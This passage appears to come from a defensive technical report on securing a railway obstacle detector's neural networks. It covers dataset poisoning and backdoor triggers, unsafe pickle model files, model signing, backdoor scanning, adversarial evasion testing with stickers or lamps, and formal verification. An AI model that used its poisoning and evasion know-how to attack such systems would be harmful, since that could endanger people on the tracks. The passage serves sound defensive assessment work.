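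Public datasets need particular care. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% (40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images, for about $60. The collection is a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy lapsed addresses and put different images there. A developer who stores the images and their hashes at the start at least keeps a fixed record of what the network learned from.

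These measures don't help if somebody stages a scene in front of the camera, because the footage is authentic. The trigger can be ordinary clothing. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts how a road scene will develop, training it to leave out a delivery rider in a yellow helmet. When at most 5% of the data in the final training stage was poisoned, the attack affected the car's planned route in 86.2% of cases. A similar rider in blue clothes triggered it in only 24.6%.

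### Model files that can run code

Many developers save models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the model when someone loads it. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls the file can make it run any code. A maintenance engineer who loads a malicious file just to inspect the network could infect the computer that prepares updates for the trains.

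The pickle format is still common. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent, popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them. The site's scanners had marked 21 files as unsafe and 2,998 as needing caution. SafeTensors, a newer format, stores the weights as plain data, so loading them runs no code from the file. But *PickleBall* (2025) warns that publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one.

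The developer should accept only the safer format, delete leftover pickle copies, and do any conversion on an isolated computer. The build software should also specify the exact version and hash of each outside model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found code that loads third-party models without checking their identity or integrity, which it calls "provenance-blind integration". A safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

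### What a signature shows

OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, maintains a common method for signing models. It works like this:

1. Software computes a hash of every file in the model and, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, writes them all into a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key.
3. The recipient checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
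4. The recipient computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue this way since March 2025. Problems arise in the last two steps. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. The train's onboard computer should check the signature automatically and, if the check fails, reject the file and treat the detector as out of service.

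A password shared between supplier and railway is a weaker substitute for a digital signature. *Modelstamp* (2026) points out that anyone who holds the password can also approve a replacement file, and that an old approval stays valid, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known fault. Compressing the network for the onboard computer changes the file, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each such change needs new hashes and a new signature.

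Google (2025) says the signature lets users verify that they are running exactly the model its developers created. If those developers trained the model on poisoned footage, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature. OpenSSF plans to add training-data sources to the signed information. This would show who vouched for the data, but the publisher could still be mistaken or lying about it.

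### The G7's bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the parts in a piece of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 minimum elements for AI systems, in seven groups. These supplement the general minimum elements, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July.

| Group | What it records | For the train detector |
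|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the inventory, when and with which tool; their signature | The supplier's signed inventory for version 3.2 |
| System-level properties | Components, data flows, inputs and outputs, intended use | Camera, network, confirmation software, link to the brakes |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, design, training method, parent models | The pre-trained network and the finished one |
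| Dataset properties | Origin, collection, labelling, hash, statistics, sensitivity, licence | Each batch of footage and who labelled it |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software, and a link to a hardware inventory | Onboard computer and its firmware |
| Security properties | Controls, certificates, known vulnerabilities | Results of backdoor scans, access rules |
| Key performance indicators | Security and operating metrics | Robustness scores, response time |

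The record of parent models is probably the most useful part for a railway. If somebody discovers a backdoor in a public pre-trained network, the operator can look up which trains use a model derived from it. The operator has to hear about the discovery first, so *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* calls for machine-readable vulnerability records for models.

The elements are voluntary, and the G7 group says an inventory is not enough by itself and has to feed tools such as vulnerability scanners. The group also lets compilers enter "unknown" for a model's hash if they have no access to the file, and an assessor should read the entries marked "unknown" first.

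### Screening the training data

To screen for outliers, software runs each training image through a network and uses the numbers from one of the last layers as a summary of the image. It then measures how far each summary lies from those of other images with the same label. A picture of a person labelled "clear" will often stand out, and a reviewer can correct the label.

If the developer flags the most unusual 1% of two million images, reviewers have 20,000 to look at, of which perhaps 400 are poisoned. Many of the others will be the rare scenes that are most important for training the detector, such as someone lying across the rails in rain, so deleting outliers automatically would make the detector worse.

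Poisoned images are harder to find when their labels are correct. *Mirage* (2026) plants a backdoor in networks that recognise objects from laser scans by attaching a patch to some objects in the training data. It leaves every label unchanged, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

### How STRIP finds a trigger

STRIP, EASA's example of a poisoning check, relies on the fact that a good trigger overrides everything else in the image. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the suspect image with *N* other images and see whether the network's answer changes. For an ordinary image it should change a lot. If the answer stays the same, the image probably contains a trigger. The measure is the average entropy, or unpredictability, of the answers:

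H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to label *i* for blend *n*. If the train detector's network typically gives "clear" 60% and "obstacle" 40%, H is 0.97. If it gives "clear" 99.9% for every blend, H is 0.01, and the software flags the image. The developer can set the threshold using only the entropies of clean images, without an example of the trigger.

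Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered images in one combination and none in the other four.

STRIP examines images, so it can find a trigger only in an image that contains one. Running it on clean test footage shows nothing about the network. Before service, the developer should run it on the training footage, where any poisoned images would be, and review the images with the lowest entropy first. The blends need to include both empty track and obstacles, because two empty lines blended together will look clear even without a trigger. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on chosen kinds of object, unless the defender already has examples. A backdoor that hides people but not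 vehicles would use such a trigger.

### Scanning the model itself

A buyer often has a network but not its training data. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested ways to detect backdoors in this situation. In each round, research teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion, which searches for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs to the same output, was arguably the most successful.

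The report scores trigger inversion by AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best team's AUC | Lowest AUC listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.93 |
| Text tasks | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 |
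| Simulated navigation | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware and network traffic | 2 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The share of backdoored models a detector catches depends on how many false alarms the buyer accepts, so an AUC alone does not give the detection rate. As a rough conversion, if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 means catching about 63% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, or about 37% while wrongly flagging 1%.

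Suppose also that one in 100 networks on offer has a backdoor, though nobody knows the real figure. A clean result from the 63% scanner then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.4%, which is useful but far from proof that the network is clean. If the scanner raises an alarm, the network is still clean in almost nine cases out of ten.

Even these figures may overstate how well the scanners work, because the teams could study sample models from the same round. Scanners built for one round of image models often did badly on another. Weak triggers can also be harder to find. Four scanners had perfect scores on language models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst scanner did roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weak triggers made little difference.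 The train's developer still can't ignore weak triggers, because a trigger doesn't have to work in every image to hide an obstacle.

Some false alarms are useful. Reese and colleagues found that clean models learn "natural Trojans", shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. If a scanner finds that a certain marker post makes the train detector report "clear", the developer has to fix the fault whether or not anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of Trojans an unsolved problem, so replacing the network is safer than repairing it.

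### Comparing explanations before and after retraining

Security scanners can use attributions directly. In TrojAI's round on malicious PDF files, a scanner that looked for unusual attributions reached an AUC of up to 0.99. Reese and colleagues caution that the approach may not suit object detection, where triggers usually have no clear effect on the attributions.

The European Space Agency's project applies the idea to a model that forecasts satellite telemetry, which engineers periodically retrain on new data. Kotowski and colleagues compute Shapley values for windows of the signal with both the old and the retrained model, then compare them. In their example, the old model relied on the normal part of the signal and the retrained one mainly on abnormal peaks, which suggested poisoned data. Engineers can run this check automatically after each retraining, without knowing anything about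 the attack.

Kotowski and colleagues report no detection rates and say they lacked real-life scenarios to calibrate the check. The lack of calibration is a serious limitation because attributions also change for benign reasons. A satellite's behaviour drifts as it ages, and two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. Without calibration, engineers can't tell how large a change should concern them.

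A railway that used this method for its bearing model could do some of the calibration itself. It could retrain the model 20 times on trusted data with different random seeds to see how much the attributions vary, then deliberately poison some copies and count how many have attributions outside that range.

Such a test would probably show that the check is better at finding general poisoning than backdoors. A backdoored model can process ordinary inputs as before, so its attributions on them need not change. Sometimes the attributions look normal even when the trigger is present. *Phantasia* (2026) describes a backdoor in models that answer questions about images, in which the attention map, a picture of which parts of the image the model weights most, shows no reliance on the trigger. The comparison also lacks a clean baseline if the old model was already poisoned.

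### Pre-trained networks

The pre-trained network the train developer starts from is the hardest part to check. It can have a safe format, a valid signature and a complete inventory and still contain a backdoor from training data the developer will never see. Further training on clean footage may not remove it. Souly and colleagues found that one backdoor faded only slowly under continued clean training. Reese and colleagues cite early work in which backdoors in image networks survived retraining for a new task.

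Training from scratch on the railway's own footage avoids the problem, and the developer should measure how much accuracy would be lost before ruling it out. If the loss is too great, the contract should give the assessor access to the supplier's training data, or at least to its records. The developer should also keep the publisher's original file, because it helps to expose later tampering, though not tampering already present in that file. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect when they could compare a model with the clean one it came from.

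Before relying on a scanner, the developer should plant backdoors in copies of the detector and count how many the scanner finds. These should include weak backdoors and ones that make the detector miss only people. The rest of the train has to withstand the kinds of backdoor that the scanner misses. The radar can help with this only if its software isn't built on the same pre-trained network as the detector.

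## Testing resistance to manipulated inputs

A network with no backdoor can still give a wrong answer when somebody alters its input. In adversarial testing, engineers find out how easily this happens by searching, as an attacker would, for alterations that change the network's label. For the train detector, this testing would supply much of the evidence on evasion needed for EASA's objective IS-03.

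### Searching for the smallest change

Let x be a camera image, stored as pixel values between 0 and 1, let δ be a change to those values, and let f be the network's label. The tester tries to

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes evasion attacks as approximate solutions to this problem. The size ‖δ‖ has several definitions. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ₂ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers often allow an ℓ∞ size of up to 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 3%.

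Such faint changes can work because their effects add up. Suppose a linear detector's score for an obstacle is 5 points above its threshold, and 1,000 pixels each have a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5, although no pixel has changed by more than three brightness steps. A real network isn't linear, so the software computes the gradient of the score for every pixel, takes a small step in the harmful direction, and repeats.

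Many attacks don't look for the smallest change, but for any change within a fixed limit ε that produces a wrong label. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, give the usual measure:

success rate(ε) = images with a wrong label after a change no larger than ε / all images tested

The remaining share is the network's robust accuracy. An attack may work well at one value of ε and badly at another, so a developer should report robust accuracy over a range of values.

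### Four decisions before the test

The tester first decides which changes are realistic for the sensor. Somebody beside the railway can put up a sticker or shine a lamp, but can't adjust individual pixels. For the bearing model, an attacker with a heater could raise the temperature reading but not the load. Testing faint pixel changes is still useful for measuring the network's margin. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest checking that any change that causes a mistake is large enough to make the mistake understandable. For the detector, the tester should also search separately for changes that hide a person and changes that create a false obstacle.

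The main test should give the tester access to the network's weights, since an attacker may obtain them too. Testing without the weights is a useful cross-check.

The third decision is how much effort to spend, usually counted in steps, restarts from new random points, or queries to the network. More steps don't make up for a poor search method. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes an attack that chooses better starting points and stops early on images that are hard to attack. It found lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of the nearly 50 defended models tested, with about a tenth of the steps.

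Finally, the tester needs a rule for when to stop, preferably written beforehand so that nobody stops at a convenient result. Suppose an attack succeeds on 31% of images after 100 steps, 38% after 200, 39% after 400 and 39% after 800. The success rate has levelled off, and the tester should move on to a different attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that includes this check, varied attacks and attacks adapted to the defence.

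### The test libraries and their upkeep

Testers rarely write attacks from scratch. These are the best-known open-source tools.

| Tool | What it offers | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks, and defences, for many kinds of model and data | Latest release in June 2026 dated from July 2025 |
| Foolbox | Evasion attacks for three common frameworks | No commits in the year to June 2026; latest release over two years old |
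| CleverHans | Evasion attacks | Inactive in January 2026 |
| AutoAttack | A fixed set of four evasion attacks | No code changes between May 2024 and September 2025 |
| RobustBench | A ranking of defended image networks, and copies of many of them | Newest ranked network dates from 2024 |

On 21 January 2026, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues checked 28 open-source projects for assessing machine-learning robustness and found that only five had received a code change in the previous 180 days (*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, 2026). They estimate that half of such projects go 180 days without a code change within about three years and five months. Popularity is a poor guide to whether a tool is maintained. CleverHans has over 6,400 stars on GitHub, and the TAID Working Group listed it for defence projects in 2025. Foolbox gets nearly 14,000 downloads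 a month, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, but its own tests specify versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow that are several years old.

Owotogbe and colleagues point out that an inactive tool may still work well. But the railway may have to repeat its tests on a retrained network years from now, so the developer should archive the complete test environment.

For the train detector, ART has the widest coverage. According to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, it handles object detection as well as classification, and NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists added support for recent YOLO networks, a popular family of object detectors. However, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), warns that an ART component for Kubeflow (a system for automating machine-learning work) can run malicious code from a model file it loads for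 testing. The flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1, which pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still showed as the latest in June. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists two more critical flaws in the same component. A developer testing a supplier's network should avoid that component and use an isolated computer.

The choice of library can also change the result. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result achieved by any attack. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in a library called AdvLib and 26% in ART on the same small photographs. Cinà and colleagues attribute differences like this to details such as the number of restarts. A developer who used only the weaker version would have thought the network much safer than it was. *AttackBench* also found faults that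 stopped many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

AutoAttack reduces this risk by fixing the settings. It combines two versions of APGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs. An image counts as resistant only if all four attacks fail on it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that some attacks fail badly on some networks, and that attacks with similar success rates may fool different images. If two attacks each fool the network on 30 images out of 100, but only 20 of those images are the same, the network's robust accuracy is 60%, not 70%.

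The standard settings won't suit the train detector because two of the four attacks try nine wrong labels for each image, and the detector has only one. The tester would have to set up a custom version, which loses some of the benefit of fixed settings.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

The most common defence is adversarial training, which runs the attacker's search during training:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over all training images, of the largest loss that any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε can cause

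The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. In each round of training, the software looks for a harmful change to each image, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed image correctly.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defended networks by how well they resist manipulated inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took all 186 defended networks from four of its lists and calculated how much accuracy they had lost on unmanipulated inputs. The lists cover networks tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 labels, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 labels.

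| Images and permitted change | Most robust network: ordinary accuracy | Most robust network: accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ up to 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ up to 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

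The last column compares defended networks with undefended ones of the same design. Bunzel's headline figures are larger, from 7.7 to 29.5 points, because their baseline is the best undefended network of any design. The same-design comparison isolates the effect of the defence better, but imperfectly, because Bunzel took the undefended accuracies from published sources, which may have used different training methods.

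Even the best-defended networks are still easy to fool. On the first and last lists, the attack makes the top network mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise label correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument that it is, and later work supporting the view that better training can make networks both accurate and resistant to manipulated inputs. The gap has narrowed over the years, but defended networks are at most 0.4 points more accurate than their undefended counterparts.

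The loss of accuracy would affect every train journey, whereas an attack may never come. The developer should train the detector with and without the defence and compare how many people each version misses in ordinary footage, especially in rain and at dusk. If the defended version misses more, the railway is probably better off with the undefended one and an independent radar. The detector may lose less accuracy than these benchmarks suggest because it has only two labels, but the developer would have to measure this.

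### Defences that fell to better tests

Croce and Hein's *AutoAttack* compares the robust accuracy that developers published for their defences with the accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the 42 CIFAR-10 defences with a published figure for changes of up to about 8/255, nine lost more than ten percentage points, while most of the others stayed within five points of their published figures. The two highest published figures, 71.2% and 68.7%, fell to 1.4% and 36.5%. Some published figures came from a subset of the test images or a different copy of the network, but this can hardly explain such large falls.

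Defences often fail because they make harmful changes harder to find without removing them. Suppose a train's software rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A slight change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. The search can therefore fail even when harmful changes exist. A tester who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, then check the resulting images on the real system.

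Random defences cause a similar problem. If the software adds random noise to each image, the same altered image may fool the network on one run and not the next. *AutoAttackFix*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, found that AutoAttack underperforms on such networks because it evaluates each image on a single run. AutoAttack's separate version for these networks averages over 20 runs at each step. RobustBench excludes most random defences, along with those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. According to its project description on Ecosyste.ms, such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

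Adaptive evaluation means designing a test around a particular defence. The team behind RobustBench considers it very useful but time-consuming and, by definition, impossible to standardise. They accept adaptive results alongside AutoAttack's, partly because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. Cullen and colleagues describe a long cycle of new defences and new attacks. Adversarial training stopped early single-step attacks, so attackers switched to multi-step ones. Defenders responded with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's outputs, and researchers then broke that too.

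A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, though an even smaller one may also work. Because a failed attack shows only that this search found no such change, an assessor should read a reported attack success rate of 2% as "at least 2%". Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that a mathematical certificate can establish a size below which no change works. The assessor should also ask who carried out the adaptive test, since a defence's designers have little reason to spend weeks trying to break it.

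### Signs of a weak test

An assessor can detect many bad tests from the results alone, without repeating them.

| What the report shows | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Success doesn't rise with more steps or a larger limit | The search is probably stuck. If the limit covers the whole brightness range, the attack can turn any image into any other and should always succeed |
| An attack that sees only outputs does better than one that uses the weights | The defence is probably hiding the gradient |
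| The attack also fails on an undefended network | The attack software is probably faulty |
| The tester used only one attack | Another attack may succeed on this network |
| The software kept the last altered image it tried instead of the best | It may have found a harmful change and thrown it away |
| Crashed runs count as resisted attacks | The network gets credit for errors in the test software |
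| The attack ignored a step that alters the image before the network | The tester attacked a different system from the one in service |

Testing an undefended network is the most useful of these checks and takes little work, because the developer usually has one already. None of the signs proves that the detector is weak, and a test that shows none of them can still miss an attack. AutoAttack has included automatic warnings for some of these problems since 2021, and the assessor should ask to see the logs.

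### Stickers, light and moving trains

RobustBench's attack rankings cover changes spread thinly over the image. A sticker does the opposite and changes a few pixels a lot. Take a faint change of 8/255 to every pixel value, and a sticker that changes each value it covers by half the brightness range. The two have the same ℓ₂ size if the sticker covers only 0.4% of the image:

(8/255)² / 0.5² ≈ 0.004

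The sticker, however, is 16 times over the limit by the ℓ∞ measure, so a network trained against the faint change has not been shown to resist the sticker. Ordinary changes in lighting can also exceed the limit. Dimming a scene by 10% lowers a pixel at brightness 200 by 20 steps, which a person might barely notice. Cullen and colleagues add that the usual limits are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image.

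Each kind of change needs its own search. For a sticker, the software may change pixels only inside a marked area, but by any amount a printer can reproduce. The same pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the tester scores it across all of them. A lamp has only a few settings, such as brightness, direction and distance. With 20 values of each, a scene has 8,000 combinations, and a simulator can try them all. A projector can add light but not remove it, so tests of projected patterns should include dusk and tunnels, where added light is most visible.

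Testers then have to convert results for single images into results for a moving train. Suppose a pattern hides an object in half the images taken as the train approaches from 600 metres to 172 metres, and the software confirms an obstacle after three detections in twelve images. If the hidden images occur at random, the software confirms the obstacle within the first 1.2 seconds in 98% of runs. If the hidden images are instead the first half, taken before the train is 386 metres away, the alarm always comes too late to prevent a collision.

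The tester should therefore run the search against the complete system, including the software that combines the images, and count the approaches in which the train would brake too late. The car tests by Wang and colleagues showed how far results for a whole product can differ from laboratory figures.

Most of this testing can use recorded approaches with the pattern added digitally. The developer should then print the most effective patterns and test them on a closed track with a dummy, because printing, glare and motion blur all affect the result. If a pattern fails in all 30 runs, its true success rate could still be almost 10% (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The runs also don't test patterns that the search missed.

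## Proving limits on what a manipulated input can do

A robustness certificate rules out the harmful changes that a search may have missed, up to a stated size. For an input x, a network f and a radius r, it is a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Developers have three main ways to prove limits on what a manipulated input can do. They can calculate how much the outputs of a trained network can change, design the network so that small changes to the input can't change its outputs much, or run the network on many noisy copies of the input and take the most common output.

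### Following ranges through the network

The simplest calculation, called interval bounds, replaces each input with a range and works out the range of every later number in the network. Take a tiny network in which x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, y lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and two units compute

a = ReLU(2x − y)

b = ReLU(x + y)

ReLU is a common step in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the developer has to prove that a − b always exceeds −0.3.

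1. The smallest value of 2x − y is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so a lies between 0.5 and 1.1.
2. In the same way, x + y lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and so does b.
3. The difference a − b therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6.

A lower bound of −0.4 doesn't prove the statement, although the statement is true. Both expressions stay positive, so ReLU changes nothing and a − b is x − 2y, which lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The interval method gave a looser bound because it combined the smallest a, which needs x = 0.4, with the largest b, which needs x = 0.6. In a deep network, this slack can build up from layer to layer, so a failed proof is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the network.

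One remedy is to split the input range. If the software splits the range of x at 0.48 and bounds the two parts separately, the lower bounds become −0.28 and −0.24, and the proof succeeds.

Another option is to keep a formula for each unit instead of a range. In the example, the formula is x − 2y, which gives the exact answer. This is harder when z, the number entering a ReLU, can be either negative or positive. For example, if z lies between −1 and 3, the software can enclose ReLU(z) between zero and the straight line 0.75 × (z + 1). At z = 0 the true value is 0 but the line allows values up to 0.75, so the bounds are again somewhat loose.

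An exact solver removes the slack by treating "z is negative" and "z is positive" as separate cases. With 20 such units there are up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. The best current tools rarely check them all, because they bound a whole group of cases at once and split it only if the bound is too loose. However, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, cites a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network.

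### What current solvers can handle

An annual competition measures the solvers' progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a statement about it and a time limit. A tool can prove the statement, produce a counterexample or return no answer. The table shows the best result on four sets of problems.

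| Problems | Inputs per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs with 100 labels | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, hard cases | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The undecided cases don't give a failure rate for typical images, because the people who proposed the photograph problems had removed many easy ones or picked hard ones. For the networks behind the last row, Ladner and colleagues also give results on 10,000 ordinary test images each. The developers had trained these networks to make proofs easier. One network labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and the solver could prove that 66.0% were labelled correctly and would still be if no pixel value changed by more than 2/255. The solver reached its limit of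 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6% of them. A similar network labelled 57.2% of images correctly, and the solver could prove that 35.5% would still be labelled correctly after changes of up to 8/255.

The second row is the most relevant to the railway's bearing model. Collins Aerospace supplied these networks, which estimate a component's remaining life from sensor readings. Seven tools settled every problem. Some of the statements concern monotonicity, meaning the estimate must move in the right direction when a reading changes. The railway could ask for a similar proof that higher vibration never lowers the predicted probability of failure.

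The tools cannot yet prove such limits for the train's camera system. The competition includes a simplified object detector from the YOLO family, for which the tools try to prove that at least one predicted box still finds the object. Its images measure only 52 by 52 pixels, and its developers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

### When the proof itself is wrong

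A solver is also software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case, NeuralSAT had 94, and the worst tool had 955. The worst tool's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

A false proof is more dangerous to a safety case than a false counterexample, which merely wastes time. It is also harder to notice, because the competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer and can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They therefore include some problems with counterexamples that ordinary searches are likely to miss. An assessor should also check what "proved" means for a given tool. For example, SobolBox's developer describes that entrant's positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", because it estimates the range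 of outputs by sampling.

Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while the train's computer rounds the result of every calculation. A proof about the mathematical network may therefore fail for the installed one if an output is very close to the limit. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. The developer can require a margin, for instance by proving that a − b exceeds −0.29 when the requirement is −0.3, and should then justify the size of that margin for the onboard computer.

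Running a second solver is a sensible precaution, and solvers are becoming easier to build. Two researchers had an AI coding agent write Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, over two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, compared with the winner's 3,164, and had no recorded errors. However, it borrows some of the winner's methods, so the two could share a mistake. In the longer term, the organisers want every solver to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

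### Proofs about collision avoidance

The collision-avoidance problems in the competition come from ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers compressed an early version of its table of advice into 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

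Proofs about these networks can cover whole regions of possible encounters, so they are more useful than a certificate for inputs near one image. The statement to be proved might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. In the original work, the ten statements took between seconds and days to verify, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of statement and network with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

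The statement was false in 47 of the 186 combinations of statement and network. Researchers checked four of the statements on all 45 networks, so this doesn't mean the finished system would cause 47 kinds of collision. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that an engineer can replay in a simulator.

Even if all ten statements are true, most of the advice remains unchecked. Christensen and colleagues cover every entry in the advice table with safety nets, which are networks combined with a lookup table that corrects their errors. In their August 2026 study, they built one safety net for turning and one for climbing or descending.

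| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections to store | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The original table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB. A bad network makes the combination of network and corrections larger, but no less correct. For climbing and descending, the corrections take up 99.4% of the space, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the total to about 20 MiB.

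The guarantee doesn't apply between entries, where the software rounds each situation to the nearest entry. The turning system has 32 values for distances of up to 56,000 feet, so neighbouring values are about 1,800 feet apart on average, though the spacing may be uneven. An earlier safety net by another team avoids this gap by using solvers to prove agreement over continuous boxes of inputs, but only for one fixed pair of aircraft speeds.

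The new study also simplifies the turning system by having both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that with the full range of speeds and distances, each part of the system's table would have about 1.2 billion entries instead of 53,792. The sizes in the table above therefore don't indicate how large a production system would be.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

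Developers can also make proofs easy by limiting how strongly a network can react. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a network with a known constant, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius in the ℓ₂ measure as

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

The √2 accounts for a change that lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest at the same time. If the train detector's scores are 2.1 for "obstacle" and 1.3 for "clear", and L is 1, the radius is 0.8 / 1.41 = 0.57. The network has to produce the scores anyway, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation and could be calculated for all ten images each second.

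This doesn't work well on an ordinary network, because multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid L that is usually too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the product is 1,024 and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.0006. Developers therefore constrain every layer to a constant of 1 during training, typically by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also train the network to keep a large gap between its two highest scores. Brau and colleagues warn that without this gap, the certified radii are correct but close to zero.

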